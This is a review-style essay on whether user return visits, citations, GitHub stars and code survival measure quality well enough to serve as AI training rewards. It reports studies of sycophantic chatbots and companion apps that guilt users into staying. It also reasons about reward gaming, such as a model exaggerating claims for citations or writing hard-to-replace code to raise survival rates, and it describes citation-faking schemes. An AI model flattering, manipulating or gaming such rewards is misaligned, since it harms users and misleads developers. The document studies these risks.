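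*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment on 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 presidential election. For up to six months, a browser extension either left a person's feeds alone or altered them in one of five ways. One version promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion. Another did the same and also demoted insults and outrage. A third added news from reliable outlets.

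On average, the five versions reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. A platform may therefore be able to pursue another goal without people spending much less time on it. But people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, and the researchers found no effect on well-being.

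A single version could improve one measure of users' interests while worsening another. Adding news reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations but worsened reported experiences by 0.068. Demoting outrage while promoting constructive posts reduced hostility by a similar amount without clearly worsening experiences. A developer who rewarded time spent would have drawn different conclusions on X and on Facebook, and neither conclusion would have reflected these differences between versions.

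These effects are small and somewhat uncertain. The extension worked only on desktop computers, but most people use social media on their phones. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, so one false positive would not be surprising. Because they changed individual feeds, they could not measure what would happen if politicians and journalists started writing for a different ranking.

### Returning to something one would rather use less

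People can say they want fewer angry tweets without giving anything up, so economists have tested such wishes by offering people money and ways to limit their own behaviour. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some received payments for temporarily cutting their social media use, and some received a tool for limiting their own future screen time.

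People who received the payments still used social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. The limits also reduced use substantially. Someone who expected to use an app exactly as much as they wanted would have no reason to set a limit in advance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social-media use. That figure depends on the model, but both experimental results suggest that some use doesn't reflect what people want.

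High retention is compatible with this finding. Suppose that someone opens an app 29 times a week but would open it only 20 times, or 31% less, with perfect self-control. Monthly retention is the same in both cases, because the person comes back either way. Daily visit counts would differ, but the nine unwanted visits would count as successes. Persistent habits are also a problem for Agarwal and colleagues' method of inferring value from return times, which assumes that impulse fades faster than value does.

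Even a user with perfect self-control may return to a product and wish that it did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks. If other students kept theirs, TikTok users wanted \$59 on average and Instagram users \$47. But to have everyone's accounts deactivated, including their own, TikTok users would have paid \$28 on average and Instagram users \$10.

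The two answers are consistent because they compare using the product with different alternatives. Let $u$ be a TikTok user's average benefit, in dollars:

$$u(\text{on, others on}) - u(\text{off, others on}) = 59$$

$$u(\text{on, others on}) - u(\text{off, others off}) = -28$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$u(\text{off, others off}) - u(\text{off, others on}) = 87,$$

which is the cost of being off TikTok while everyone else is on it. Return visits depend on the first comparison. A student who opens the app every day reveals that staying is better than leaving alone, and no retention figure, however high, can reveal whether the student would prefer a world without it.

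The participants were students, who may mind being left out more than other people do. The trap should also be weaker for a private chatbot, because people who don't use one aren't left out socially. Some pressure could remain where classmates or colleagues all use the same assistant. Self-control problems apply more directly to chatbots, because a chatbot is always available and can adapt to the person using it.

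### Flattery

A chatbot can also draw people back for reasons that have little to do with how well it helps them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

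The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where forum readers had found them at fault, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the effect of the flattering version on scales from 1 to 7.

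| Experiment | People | Belief that one was right | Willingness to make amends | Likelihood of using the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone also varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source also varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and trusted their source more. In the experiment that varied the stated source, people trusted advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but flattery affected their judgment just as much. When participants wrote a message to the other person, half of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest.

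If people act on these intentions, a reward for return visits would favour the flattering model. This fits the press account of GPT-4o, in which return visits counted in favour of a model that staff had doubts about. The harm may be harder for users to notice than with clickbait, where people discover that the headline misled them. Someone who never apologises to a friend may not connect the lost friendship with the model's advice.

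In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the live chats used two versions of GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was instructed to treat them as the opposite. There was no neutral version, so some of the difference may come from people avoiding a chatbot that condemns them, and a tactful but honest adviser might do better. The conflicts were also ambiguous, and nobody had established who was at fault, so being less willing to apologise was not always a mistake. Participants answered the question about future use minutes after a single conversation, and the experiments did not record whether anyone came back.

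### Goodbyes

Companion apps provide a more direct test, because a user who says goodbye has stated a preference that the app can respect or resist. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used emotional pressure, such as guilting the user, hinting that there was more to say, or pretending to physically hold the user back. The rate ranged from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no such replies.

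The audit doesn't show why the apps replied this way. Companies that earn money from longer use have a motive to encourage such replies, but a language model playing a devoted companion might also learn them from romantic fiction, without any reward for retention. Chai, which had tested reward models for their effect on 30-day retention, had the lowest rate of such replies of the five. At Meta, training on heart reactions had produced the opposite fault, a model that said goodbye too readily.

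To measure the effect of these replies, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six scripted replies, and participants could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange in an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
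|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people talking for longer, and enjoyment did not explain the increase. The teasing hint kept people talking by making them curious. In all the manipulative conditions, some of the extra messages came from angry people arguing with the chatbot or telling it off. In three quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the user said again that they wanted to leave. Many people stayed to be polite. If conversation length were the reward, the chatbot would be rewarded for all of these extra messages.

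Rewarding return visits might work better, but only against the cruder tactics. Clinging and coercive replies greatly increased people's intention to quit, so the reward could discourage such replies, much as long-run results penalised clickbait. The teasing hint kept people longest and did not significantly change their intention to quit, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. "You're leaving already?" also had no clear effect on intention to quit.

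The two experiments are only partly comparable, because one measured behaviour after a real conversation and the other measured intentions after a single exchange in a fictional app. A teasing hint that amuses people once may irritate them when it is repeated. A follow-up with 1,160 people found that the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, but it tested only first conversations.

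### Wanting without liking

Repeated contact distinguishes a habit from a first impression. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated contact by having 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and returned a month later for a final survey.

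The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot tried to build a relationship, for instance by joking, claiming feelings or showing a personal interest in the user. They did this with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to such behaviour. If $h$ is the model's normal internal state and $v$ is the vector, the altered state is

$$h' = h + \lambda v.$$

The five settings of $\lambda$ ranged from −1, which made the model cold and formal, to 1, which made it very warm. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved as if $\lambda$ were about 0.28. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or politics, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations.

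Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, and in this trial the two diverged. People never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones, but in the first conversation they rated the warm ones 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, that advantage had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the warm versions and partly because they grew used to the cold ones.

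Signs of attachment, by contrast, increased. Sadness at the end of conversations was on average 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose over the month in every group, and faster with warmer models. People also felt less understood as the month went on, and this decline was faster with warmer models. Warmer models increased people's intentions to seek AI companionship, but four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' mental or social health.

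A developer who trained on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people value warmth. Waiting a month would correct much of that error if the developer asked users how engaging they found the chatbot, but might make it worse if the developer rewarded signs that users wanted to continue. Both appeal and attachment peaked at moderate levels of warmth, however, so training on either signal would probably produce a friendly model rather than an extravagantly affectionate one.

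Sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so the rise may reflect the approaching end more than a steadily growing bond. The main comparison is also between warm models and deliberately cold ones, which few companies would sell. Because the study required a conversation every weekday, Kirk and colleagues could not observe how often people would have chosen to return to each version.

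## Observational studies: do citations and forks track quality?

Companies keep most records of return visits private, but citations, forks and code histories are public, so outsiders can compare them with other evidence of quality. Citation counts correlate fairly well with expert ratings of whole university departments in some fields, but only weakly with ratings of single papers. They are a poor guide to whether other researchers will get the same result when they repeat a study. Stars and forks mostly measure attention, and how long code survives depends a good deal on where it is in a project.

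### What a citation records

Scientists cite papers to credit an idea, but also to give background, criticise a method or satisfy a reviewer. In *Status drives how we cite* (2020), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues asked 9,380 authors how much particular references had influenced their work. The respondents rated the influence of 54% of the 17,154 references as "minor" or "very minor". A minor influence might be an extra sentence in the discussion, and a very minor one meant the paper would have been much the same without the reference.

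References to highly cited papers were more likely to reflect a major influence, such as shaping the choice of theory or method. The chance was 6.2% for a reference to a paper with one citation and 15.6% for a paper with 1,000. If that rate held for all 1,000 citations, the highly cited paper would have been a major influence about 156 times and the other 0.06 times. That ratio is roughly 2,500 to 1, so the raw citation ratio of 1,000 to 1 would understate the difference in influence.

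Influence differs from quality, though. Teplitskiy and colleagues asked authors to rate papers and showed the citation counts to a random subset of them. Among papers in the less cited half of their field, seeing the count lowered the raters' opinions of the work. A low count therefore partly causes low esteem as well as reflecting it.

*Theory of citing* (2011) is more pessimistic, estimating that authors copy 70% to 90% of citations from other papers' reference lists. The estimate is based on misprints in references to twelve famous papers. Most of the misprints were identical to earlier ones, which suggests that authors had copied the reference. But an author who copies a reference may still read the paper, and the survey suggests that nearly half of references have at least a moderate influence.

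Citations also miss some influence. *Does evaluative scientometrics lose its main focus on scientific quality* describes studies by MacRoberts and MacRoberts, who found that scientists used some publications without citing them and credited others only through secondary sources. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* reports that Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, thought citations reflected a paper's usefulness to the people citing it. That usefulness can be rhetorical, as when a paper happens to support the citing author's argument.

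### Agreement with expert reviewers

Britain's Research Excellence Framework allows an unusually large comparison between citations and expert opinion. In 2014 universities submitted 190,962 publications, and expert panels gave four stars to those they considered world-leading. *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review* (Traag and Waltman, 2018) compared the share of each institution's work in a field that received four stars with the share that ranked among the most cited 10% of papers from the same field and year.

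The correlation was above 0.8 in five fields, including physics at 0.86, but only 0.39 in mathematics. About 30% of all publications received four stars. Replacing the physics panel with citation counts would have changed the typical institution's four-star share by about 3 percentage points, and Traag and Waltman's model of disagreement among reviewers suggests that a second panel might have changed it almost as much.

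Agreement about single papers is much weaker. The *Metric Tide* report, an official study of the same exercise, found correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4. *What is the impact of a research publication?* (Fazel and Wolf, 2017) describes mostly weak to moderate correlations for psychiatry, psychology and neurology.

Traag and Waltman suggest that errors cancel out when one looks at whole institutions. One paper gets extra citations because its topic is fashionable and another goes unnoticed through bad luck, but an average over many papers evens much of this out. A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Let $r$ be the correlation between citations and expert scores for single papers, and let $h$ be the share of the variation in expert scores that lies between institutions instead of within them. If the errors are independent, the correlation between averages of $n$ papers is

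$$R_n = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + \dfrac{1-r^2}{1+(n-1)h}}}.$$

With $r = 0.3$ and $h = 0.1$, the correlation rises from 0.30 for one paper to 0.72 for 100 papers and 0.82 for 200. The same weak signal can therefore produce both sets of findings. If institutions did not differ in quality ($h = 0$), averaging would not raise the correlation.

A developer who rewards each output separately has to rely on $r$. If citations and expert scores both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.3 means experts prefer the more cited of two papers only about 60% of the time. Tong and colleagues' labels probably do somewhat better, because the team kept only pairs with a clear gap in citations. Some of the disagreement between citations and expert scores also comes from inconsistency among reviewers. If two panels' scores for the same papers had a correlation of 0.5, citations would correlate at 0.3/√0.5, or about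 0.42, with the average score from a very large number of panels.

Training also averages over many outputs, so random errors can cancel given enough data, but errors that all the outputs share remain. A physics department usually has papers on both fashionable and unfashionable topics, whereas a model can learn to write only about fashionable ones. The reward would then be too high for every paper, and averaging over more of them would not correct it.

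Total counts can also make a measure look better than it is. Traag and Waltman multiplied two unrelated quantities by an institution's size, which alone produced a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8. In mathematics, the correlation between the total numbers of four-star and highly cited papers was 0.96, compared with 0.39 for the shares of papers in each category. A developer who validated a reward on totals from software projects of very different sizes could overestimate how well it tracks quality for the same reason.

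### Citations and replication

Expert ratings are opinions, so a stricter test is whether a paper's results hold up when the study is repeated. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a large team repeated studies from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They found that 49.3% of the papers replicated by the usual standard, which is a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original.

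Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers from three earlier replication projects in psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Half had failed to replicate, and by the end of 2019 these had on average 153 more citations than the papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. Experts who bet on the results beforehand had predicted them well, and the papers they doubted also had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a finding is more interesting, although they could not test this with their data.

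The press release misstated the result as "153 times" more citations. The statistician Andrew Gelman corrected this in a 2024 blog post with the same title as the paper. He also agreed with Carol Ting, who had written to him, that missing a significance threshold once does not make a paper "nonreplicable". One reader of the post suspected that replicators choose papers that are both prominent and doubtful, which could produce the pattern by itself. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had tried to avoid this by using projects with objective selection rules. Another reader noted that surprising results are more likely to be flukes and also attract more attention, so the pattern could arise without lax reviewers. Under either explanation, rewarding a model for citations would create an incentive to favour such results.

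Larger samples do not confirm that papers that fail to replicate attract more citations. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) used 190 replication attempts, of which 80 succeeded. Its estimates imply that doubling a paper's citations is associated with about 5% higher odds of replication, with a range from roughly 10% lower to 20% higher. Ruben Arslan's *Revised* (2019) found no association among about 100 psychology papers.

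Dougherty and Horne also used software to check 45,144 psychology and neuroscience articles for statistical mistakes. Articles with a mistake that changed whether a result counted as significant averaged 52 citations, compared with 47 for the rest. That difference disappeared once they adjusted for factors such as year and journal. Citation counts in these fields therefore seem nearly uninformative about reliability, rather than higher for less reliable work.

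Systems biology may be different. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports about 30% more citations for papers with reproducible models between 2013 and 2020. This may be because scientists have to get a computer model to run before they can build on it, whereas they can cite a psychology experiment without repeating it.

Replication is also only one aspect of good research. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* compared several measures of repeatability with other possible signs of credibility, and the median correlation was 0.08 in magnitude. So a developer could not fix a citation reward just by adding one more indicator of sound work.

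### Do citations fall after a failed replication?

If waiting made citations a more accurate signal of quality, they should fall after other researchers fail to repeat a result. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 papers before and after a failed replication. They estimated that the papers received 14% fewer citations afterward than they otherwise would have, or about 21 a year instead of 24, and that the gap grew with time. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* studied 98 articles and estimated a fall of 5% to 9%, which could have been due to chance.

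Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of later citations to papers that failed to replicate acknowledged the failure. Many citing authors seem either not to know about it or not to mention it.

A correction this small would do little to discourage exaggeration. Suppose that exaggerating a claim raises a paper's citations by 20%, and a failed replication then cuts them by 14%. The paper would still receive 1.2 × 0.86 = 1.03 times as many citations as an honest version. A model rewarded for citations would therefore gain from exaggerating even if a failed replication were certain.

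The 14% is an average from observational data, and researchers do not choose papers for replication at random. Other criticism of the same papers may have caused some of the decline. Wallrich and Röseler (2026) are addressing this by using a library of over 1,000 replications to compare papers that failed to replicate with similar papers outside that group.

### Work that scientists recognise late

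Early citation counts can also be too low for novel papers. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that novel papers take longer to gain recognition and are less likely to rank among the most cited when the count covers only a short period. They used the citation histories of 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 and measured novelty by whether an article combined earlier knowledge in new ways.

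Novel papers also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors than expected (an impact factor is the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles). Training on journal tiers, Gong and colleagues' alternative, could therefore be biased against novel papers, as early citation counts are.

The extreme cases are "Sleeping Beauties", papers that go almost unnoticed for years or decades before attracting intense interest. In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015), Ke and colleagues measure this with a "beauty coefficient". They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year, $c_0$, to those in its peak year, $c_{t_m}$, and add up how far the actual yearly counts, $c_t$, fall below the line:

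$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\dfrac{c_{t_m}-c_0}{t_m}\,t + c_0 - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}$$

A paper whose citations rise steadily to their peak scores 0. One with no citations for 20 years and then 40 in the next year scores 380. With two citations a year over those 20 years, it would score about 180, because it was less neglected before its peak.

Ke and colleagues report that existing models of citation growth cannot predict late recognition. The most extreme Sleeping Beauties often became important outside the discipline where they first appeared. This is a problem for any predictor built on early reactions, since the readers who eventually value a paper may not have seen it yet.

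Few papers are ignored for years and then heavily cited. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), van Raan describes a continuous range from mild to extreme cases and cites an earlier finding that the longer a paper goes almost uncited, the more rapidly its chance of later recognition falls. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* notes that in psychology very few articles become highly cited after the usual counting period. Nearly 40% receive five citations or fewer in their first three years, and most of these will stay obscure.

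The right citation window for a training set depends on what the developer wants from the model. Two or three years may be enough to separate typical papers with large differences in citations. For novel work, ten years seems a safer minimum, though no finite window would catch every Sleeping Beauty. The developer could check a three-year window on older papers by counting how many of the most cited after 15 years ranked low after three.

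With a long citation window, the training examples go out of date. A training set built in 2026 with ten years of citations for every paper would stop at 2016, a year before researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A predictor trained on it would learn what made papers influential when machine learning was a rather different field. Tong and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on papers from 2025, but their test measures only early popularity.

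### Stars, forks and downloads

Software leaves several kinds of record, and each can rise for reasons unrelated to quality, even without deliberate inflation.

| Signal | What it records | Innocent reasons for a high figure |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | People bookmarked the project | Publicity, or a recent release |
| Forks | People copied the project | Practice, or making variations for fun |
| Downloads | People or programs fetched a copy | A popular package depends on it |
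| Surviving code | Nobody has changed the lines | Rewriting costs too much, or nobody works on that file |

According to *Cross-Ecosystem Packages As Multilingual* (2026), *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018) found that three quarters of developers look at a project's star count before using or contributing to it. But the 2018 study also found that projects tend to gain stars fastest just after they become public, when few people can have used them for long.

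Forks seem to require more commitment, but some mean little. *On the Popularity of GitHub Applications* (2015) gives two examples. One much-forked project exists only to let people practise forking, and many people copied the puzzle game *2048* to make their own versions. Programmers also fork a project to propose a change to it, so a fork may mean that someone found a fault.

The same study found a rank correlation of 0.55 between stars and forks, and 0.68 between stars and the number of other projects that use the software. If the underlying quantities follow bell curves, then of two randomly chosen projects, the one with more stars would have more forks about 70% of the time and more client projects about 75% of the time. Both correlations compare one form of popularity with another, so they don't show whether popular projects have fewer defects.

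Downloads may be closer to real use than stars are. *Evolving Collaboration, Dependencies, and Use in the Rust Open Source Software Ecosystem* (2022) gives the example of a technical library that works in the background and may have many downloads but few stars. Rewarding a model for stars would do little to encourage it to write such a library. But a program can also be downloaded because other programs depend on it. *On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics* (2019) cites an analysis of 13,000 popular JavaScript packages in which the downloads of related packages strongly affected a package's own. It also warns that studies of popularity are hard to compare because they measure different things.

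### How long AI-written code survives

Code survival might seem a better measure, because keeping bad code causes problems. GitClear, a company that analyses programming activity, reported that as AI assistants spread, programmers were rewriting or undoing more code within two weeks of writing it. This raised worries that AI-written code was disposable. To test this, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) that 215 open-source projects had accepted. They followed each line until someone changed it or, if no one did, until the end of 2025, which gave at least five months of follow-up.

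| Source of the code | Lines later changed, each pull request counted equally | Lines later changed, each line counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34.5% | 30.1% |
| Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code | 24.1% | 23.3% |
| Devin, a more autonomous agent | 38.0% | 23.6% |

When each pull request counted equally, the hazard ratio was 0.83, meaning that at any given time an unchanged line from an agent was about 17% less likely to be changed than one from a person in the same project. The difference was no longer statistically significant when each line counted equally, because a few huge pull requests dominated the result, including one that supplied 41.6% of Devin's lines. A developer using line survival as a reward would also have to choose a weighting, and that choice could change which agent appeared better.

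Attribution to agents is also imperfect. In a sample of 325 pull requests credited to agents, the agent did all the substantive work in 67%, and people had contributed to at least another 28%.

Rahman and colleagues stress that changed code is not necessarily defective. Only about a third of the later changes were bug fixes (35.6% for agents' code and 32.5% for people's), and slightly more were improvements or new features. Code can therefore fail to survive because its project is thriving, while code in an abandoned project survives indefinitely.

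A file's size and recent history predicted whether someone would change an agent's code better than the code itself did, scoring 0.78 against 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Location thus plays a similar role to exposure in citations. An agent rewarded when its code survives could learn to put that code in new files that nobody else touches, without writing it any better. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that code that is probably AI-written is reused across files less often than human code. People may have fewer reasons to change code that has fewer connections to the rest of a project.

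Reverts, in which someone undoes a whole change, are a clearer sign of dissatisfaction. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that programmers reverted changes by Claude Code 32% less often than human changes. But they reverted only about 1% of Claude Code's changes, so reverts provide no information about nearly all of its work.

Code that survives and is never reverted may still contain faults that nobody has noticed. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, found that code from three language models was generally simpler than human code but contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. A programmer could keep such code for years because it is short and works.

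Programmers also usually keep code they know is faulty if replacing it would be more trouble than living with its faults. An agent can therefore raise the survival rate of its code by reducing the faults or by making the code harder to replace. Long, tangled code that other parts of the project depend on may survive longer than a simple function that anyone could improve in ten minutes.

### What these correlations can tell a developer

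Correlations in existing records are most useful for ruling out reward signals. If citations barely distinguish psychology results that replicate from those that do not, a model trained to predict citations is unlikely to learn the difference. Better training methods or more citation data would not solve that problem, so the developer would need labels from replication studies.

A high correlation is weaker evidence in favour of a signal, because it depends on how people have behaved so far. Scientists already compete for citations, and Dougherty and Horne think this has made the counts less valid, as Goodhart's law predicts. But scientists can write only a few papers a year, and most have spent a long time becoming expert in one topic. A model can change a paper's topic and title, and the confidence of its claims, with almost no effort. Citation counts vary with the length of a title and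 whether it contains a colon, so a model rewarded for citations could learn to adjust even these details.

The same applies to code. Rahman and colleagues studied agents that, as far as anyone has reported, developers were not training to write lines that last for months. If developers started doing so and more code then survived, the code might have fewer faults, be in files that are edited less often, or be harder to replace. To find out which, a developer would have to take random samples of surviving code from before and after the training, search both samples for defects, and measure how long programmers take to modify the code in each.

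## Forensic studies: how citations, stars and downloads are faked

When careers or sales depend on adoption records, some people inflate or fake them. Italian scientists cited themselves more after the government tied promotion to citation counts. Merchants sell citations for about \$6 each and GitHub stars for as little as 10 cents. Researchers can detect much of this because forgers tend to work quickly and in bulk, but fakes added slowly and in small numbers would be harder to detect.

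### Italy's promotion rules

Italy reformed its universities in 2010, partly in response to complaints of favouritism. Scientists who wanted to become associate or full professors first had to pass a national accreditation. In the sciences and engineering, candidates generally had to beat a threshold on two of three measures: journal articles, citations and the h-index. The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of a scientist's papers have at least *h* citations each. Scientists' citations of their own work counted towards the citation total and the h-index.

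Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues (2018), in *Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions*, followed nearly 900 scientists in four fields from 2002 to 2014. Self-citation did not rise significantly in applied economics, where committees ignored citation counts. In managerial engineering, where committees used citation counts, self-citations between 2011 and 2014 rose by 179% among assistant professors, 91% among associate professors and 43% among full professors. They also rose in psychiatry and genetics. In all three fields, the growth was strongest among less cited scientists, who had more to gain.

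Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021) found a smaller effect in a larger study, *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, which examined 15,037 professors in fields judged on citations. Self-citations per publication rose 15%, from 1.74 in 2008–2012 to 2.00 in 2013–2017. After adjusting for factors such as the number of co-authors and each professor's specialisation, they put the rise at 9.5%. It occurred in every discipline and rank, with few extreme cases. They caution that some professors may simply have taken more care to credit relevant earlier work, though this too would have raised the count without making the work any better.

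Self-citation figures do not reveal colleagues who agree to cite one another. To capture both, Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, measured each country's "inwardness":

$$\text{inwardness} = \frac{\text{citations from papers that share a country with the cited paper}}{\text{all citations to the country's papers}} \times 100$$

They compared Italy with ten other countries. The table gives the rise in inwardness in percentage points.

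| Country | 2000–2008 | 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.82 | 8.29 |
| Germany | 1.69 | 5.47 |
| United Kingdom | 1.45 | 4.40 |
| Netherlands | 2.00 | 3.54 |
| Canada | 1.04 | 3.43 |
| Sweden and Switzerland (each) | 0.94 | 3.32 |
| Belgium | 1.42 | 3.29 |
| Japan | 0.60 | 3.20 |
| United States | 0.14 | 2.87 |
| France | 1.57 | 2.68 |

Italy's rise exceeded the average of the other ten by 0.6 points in the first period and by 4.7 points in the second, when Italy had the largest rise in 23 of 27 fields.

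Abramo and colleagues object that the measure is too broad. If an American paper cites a paper by an Italian and an American, the citation counts towards Italy's inwardness even though no Italian made it. Inwardness can also rise when citations from abroad fall. The data include humanities scholars and company researchers, to whom the citation thresholds did not apply. The analysis also does not adjust for other possible causes.

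Baccini and colleagues answer some of these objections. International collaboration can raise inwardness, but Italy's level of collaboration stayed low and stable. A sudden narrowing of research topics could also raise it, but this would have had to happen across most fields, in Italy alone, just as the rules changed. The rise also seems to begin around 2010, before the rules took effect. Baccini and colleagues explain that the measure counts each citation in the year the cited paper was published, so a scientist who responded to the rules in 2013 by citing a 2010 paper would raise the figure for 2010.

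The comparison with applied economics and the timing across Italy make it likely that scientists responded to the rules, though the size of the response is uncertain. Seeber and colleagues recommend excluding self-citations from the totals and giving less weight to repeated citations from the same author. Excluding self-citations may not remove the incentive to make them. Abramo and colleagues quote an estimate that each self-citation leads to about one extra citation from other people after one year and three after five. The estimate need not be causal, since active scientists may collect more citations of both kinds. But if self-citations do attract citations from others, counting citations later would increase the benefit of self-citing.

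### Coerced, planted and purchased citations

Self-citations can be identified because the citing and cited papers share an author. Reviewers can also press authors to cite the reviewers' own papers, and editors can demand citations to their journals. These citations come from real scientists in real publications, so a citation count doesn't distinguish them from others. Abramo and colleagues note that large-scale analyses would miss them.

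Forgers can also fake citations without involving real scientists. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) invented an author and a university, and had ChatGPT write 20 articles on fake news under the author's name. The articles cited only the author's own work. The team uploaded them to three preprint servers, which host papers before peer review. Google Scholar, a free search engine for research, then credited the author with 380 citations, the number that 20 papers produce if each cites the other 19. This made the invented author the site's 36th most cited scientist on fake news.

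The fake citations were counted because Google Scholar indexed documents without checking who wrote them or whether they had any merit. It even listed some papers that existed only as entries in the fake bibliographies. One server deleted its copies of the documents after two weeks, but the citations from them remained, so a forger could remove the evidence and still benefit.

Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013), in *The Google Scholar Experiment*, used fake papers to inflate citation counts on Google Scholar. Twelve years later, and a year after a cat named Larry became the most cited cat on the site, Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, found no sign that Google had acted on the problem.

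Ibrahim and colleagues also bought citations from a service that advertised an "H-index & Citations Booster". It charged \$300 for 50 citations or \$500 for 100. They paid for 50, and within 40 days the citations appeared in five papers. Four of the papers had been published one after another in a special issue of a journal devoted mainly to chemistry, though they cited work on fake news. Other researchers had received identical blocks of citations from the same papers, which suggests that the seller filled several orders at once.

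According to ALPSP, an association of scholarly publishers, paper mills that used to sell manuscripts are starting to sell citations in packages of 10, 25 or 50, perhaps because some customers can now write papers with AI and need only the citations.

In *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026) started from five accounts they suspected of supplying citations on ResearchGate, a site where scientists share papers. The accounts had uploaded 2,988 papers, many apparently written by language models. The researchers looked for papers with identical reference lists, since even closely related studies rarely cite exactly the same works. They found 240 groups of such papers, which supplied 224 of one author's 436 citations and 22 of another author's 27.

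A collection of almost 35,000 physics papers contained 309 such groups, or about 0.9 per 100 papers, compared with 8 per 100 on ResearchGate. The physics groups were mostly very small, and some appeared only because the data left out references to papers outside the collection. The ResearchGate data are also missing about three quarters of references, so some lists that look identical may actually differ.

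Being cited in such a group does not prove guilt, because sellers may add references to uninvolved scientists as camouflage. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* describes how a data scientist, while checking who had cited her work, discovered a separate network of fake preprints made by rewording genuine research with language models. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* reports that the researchers who gained the most citations denied involvement and said they had reported the articles to publishers. A developer who penalised every beneficiary could punish people who had no part in the fraud.

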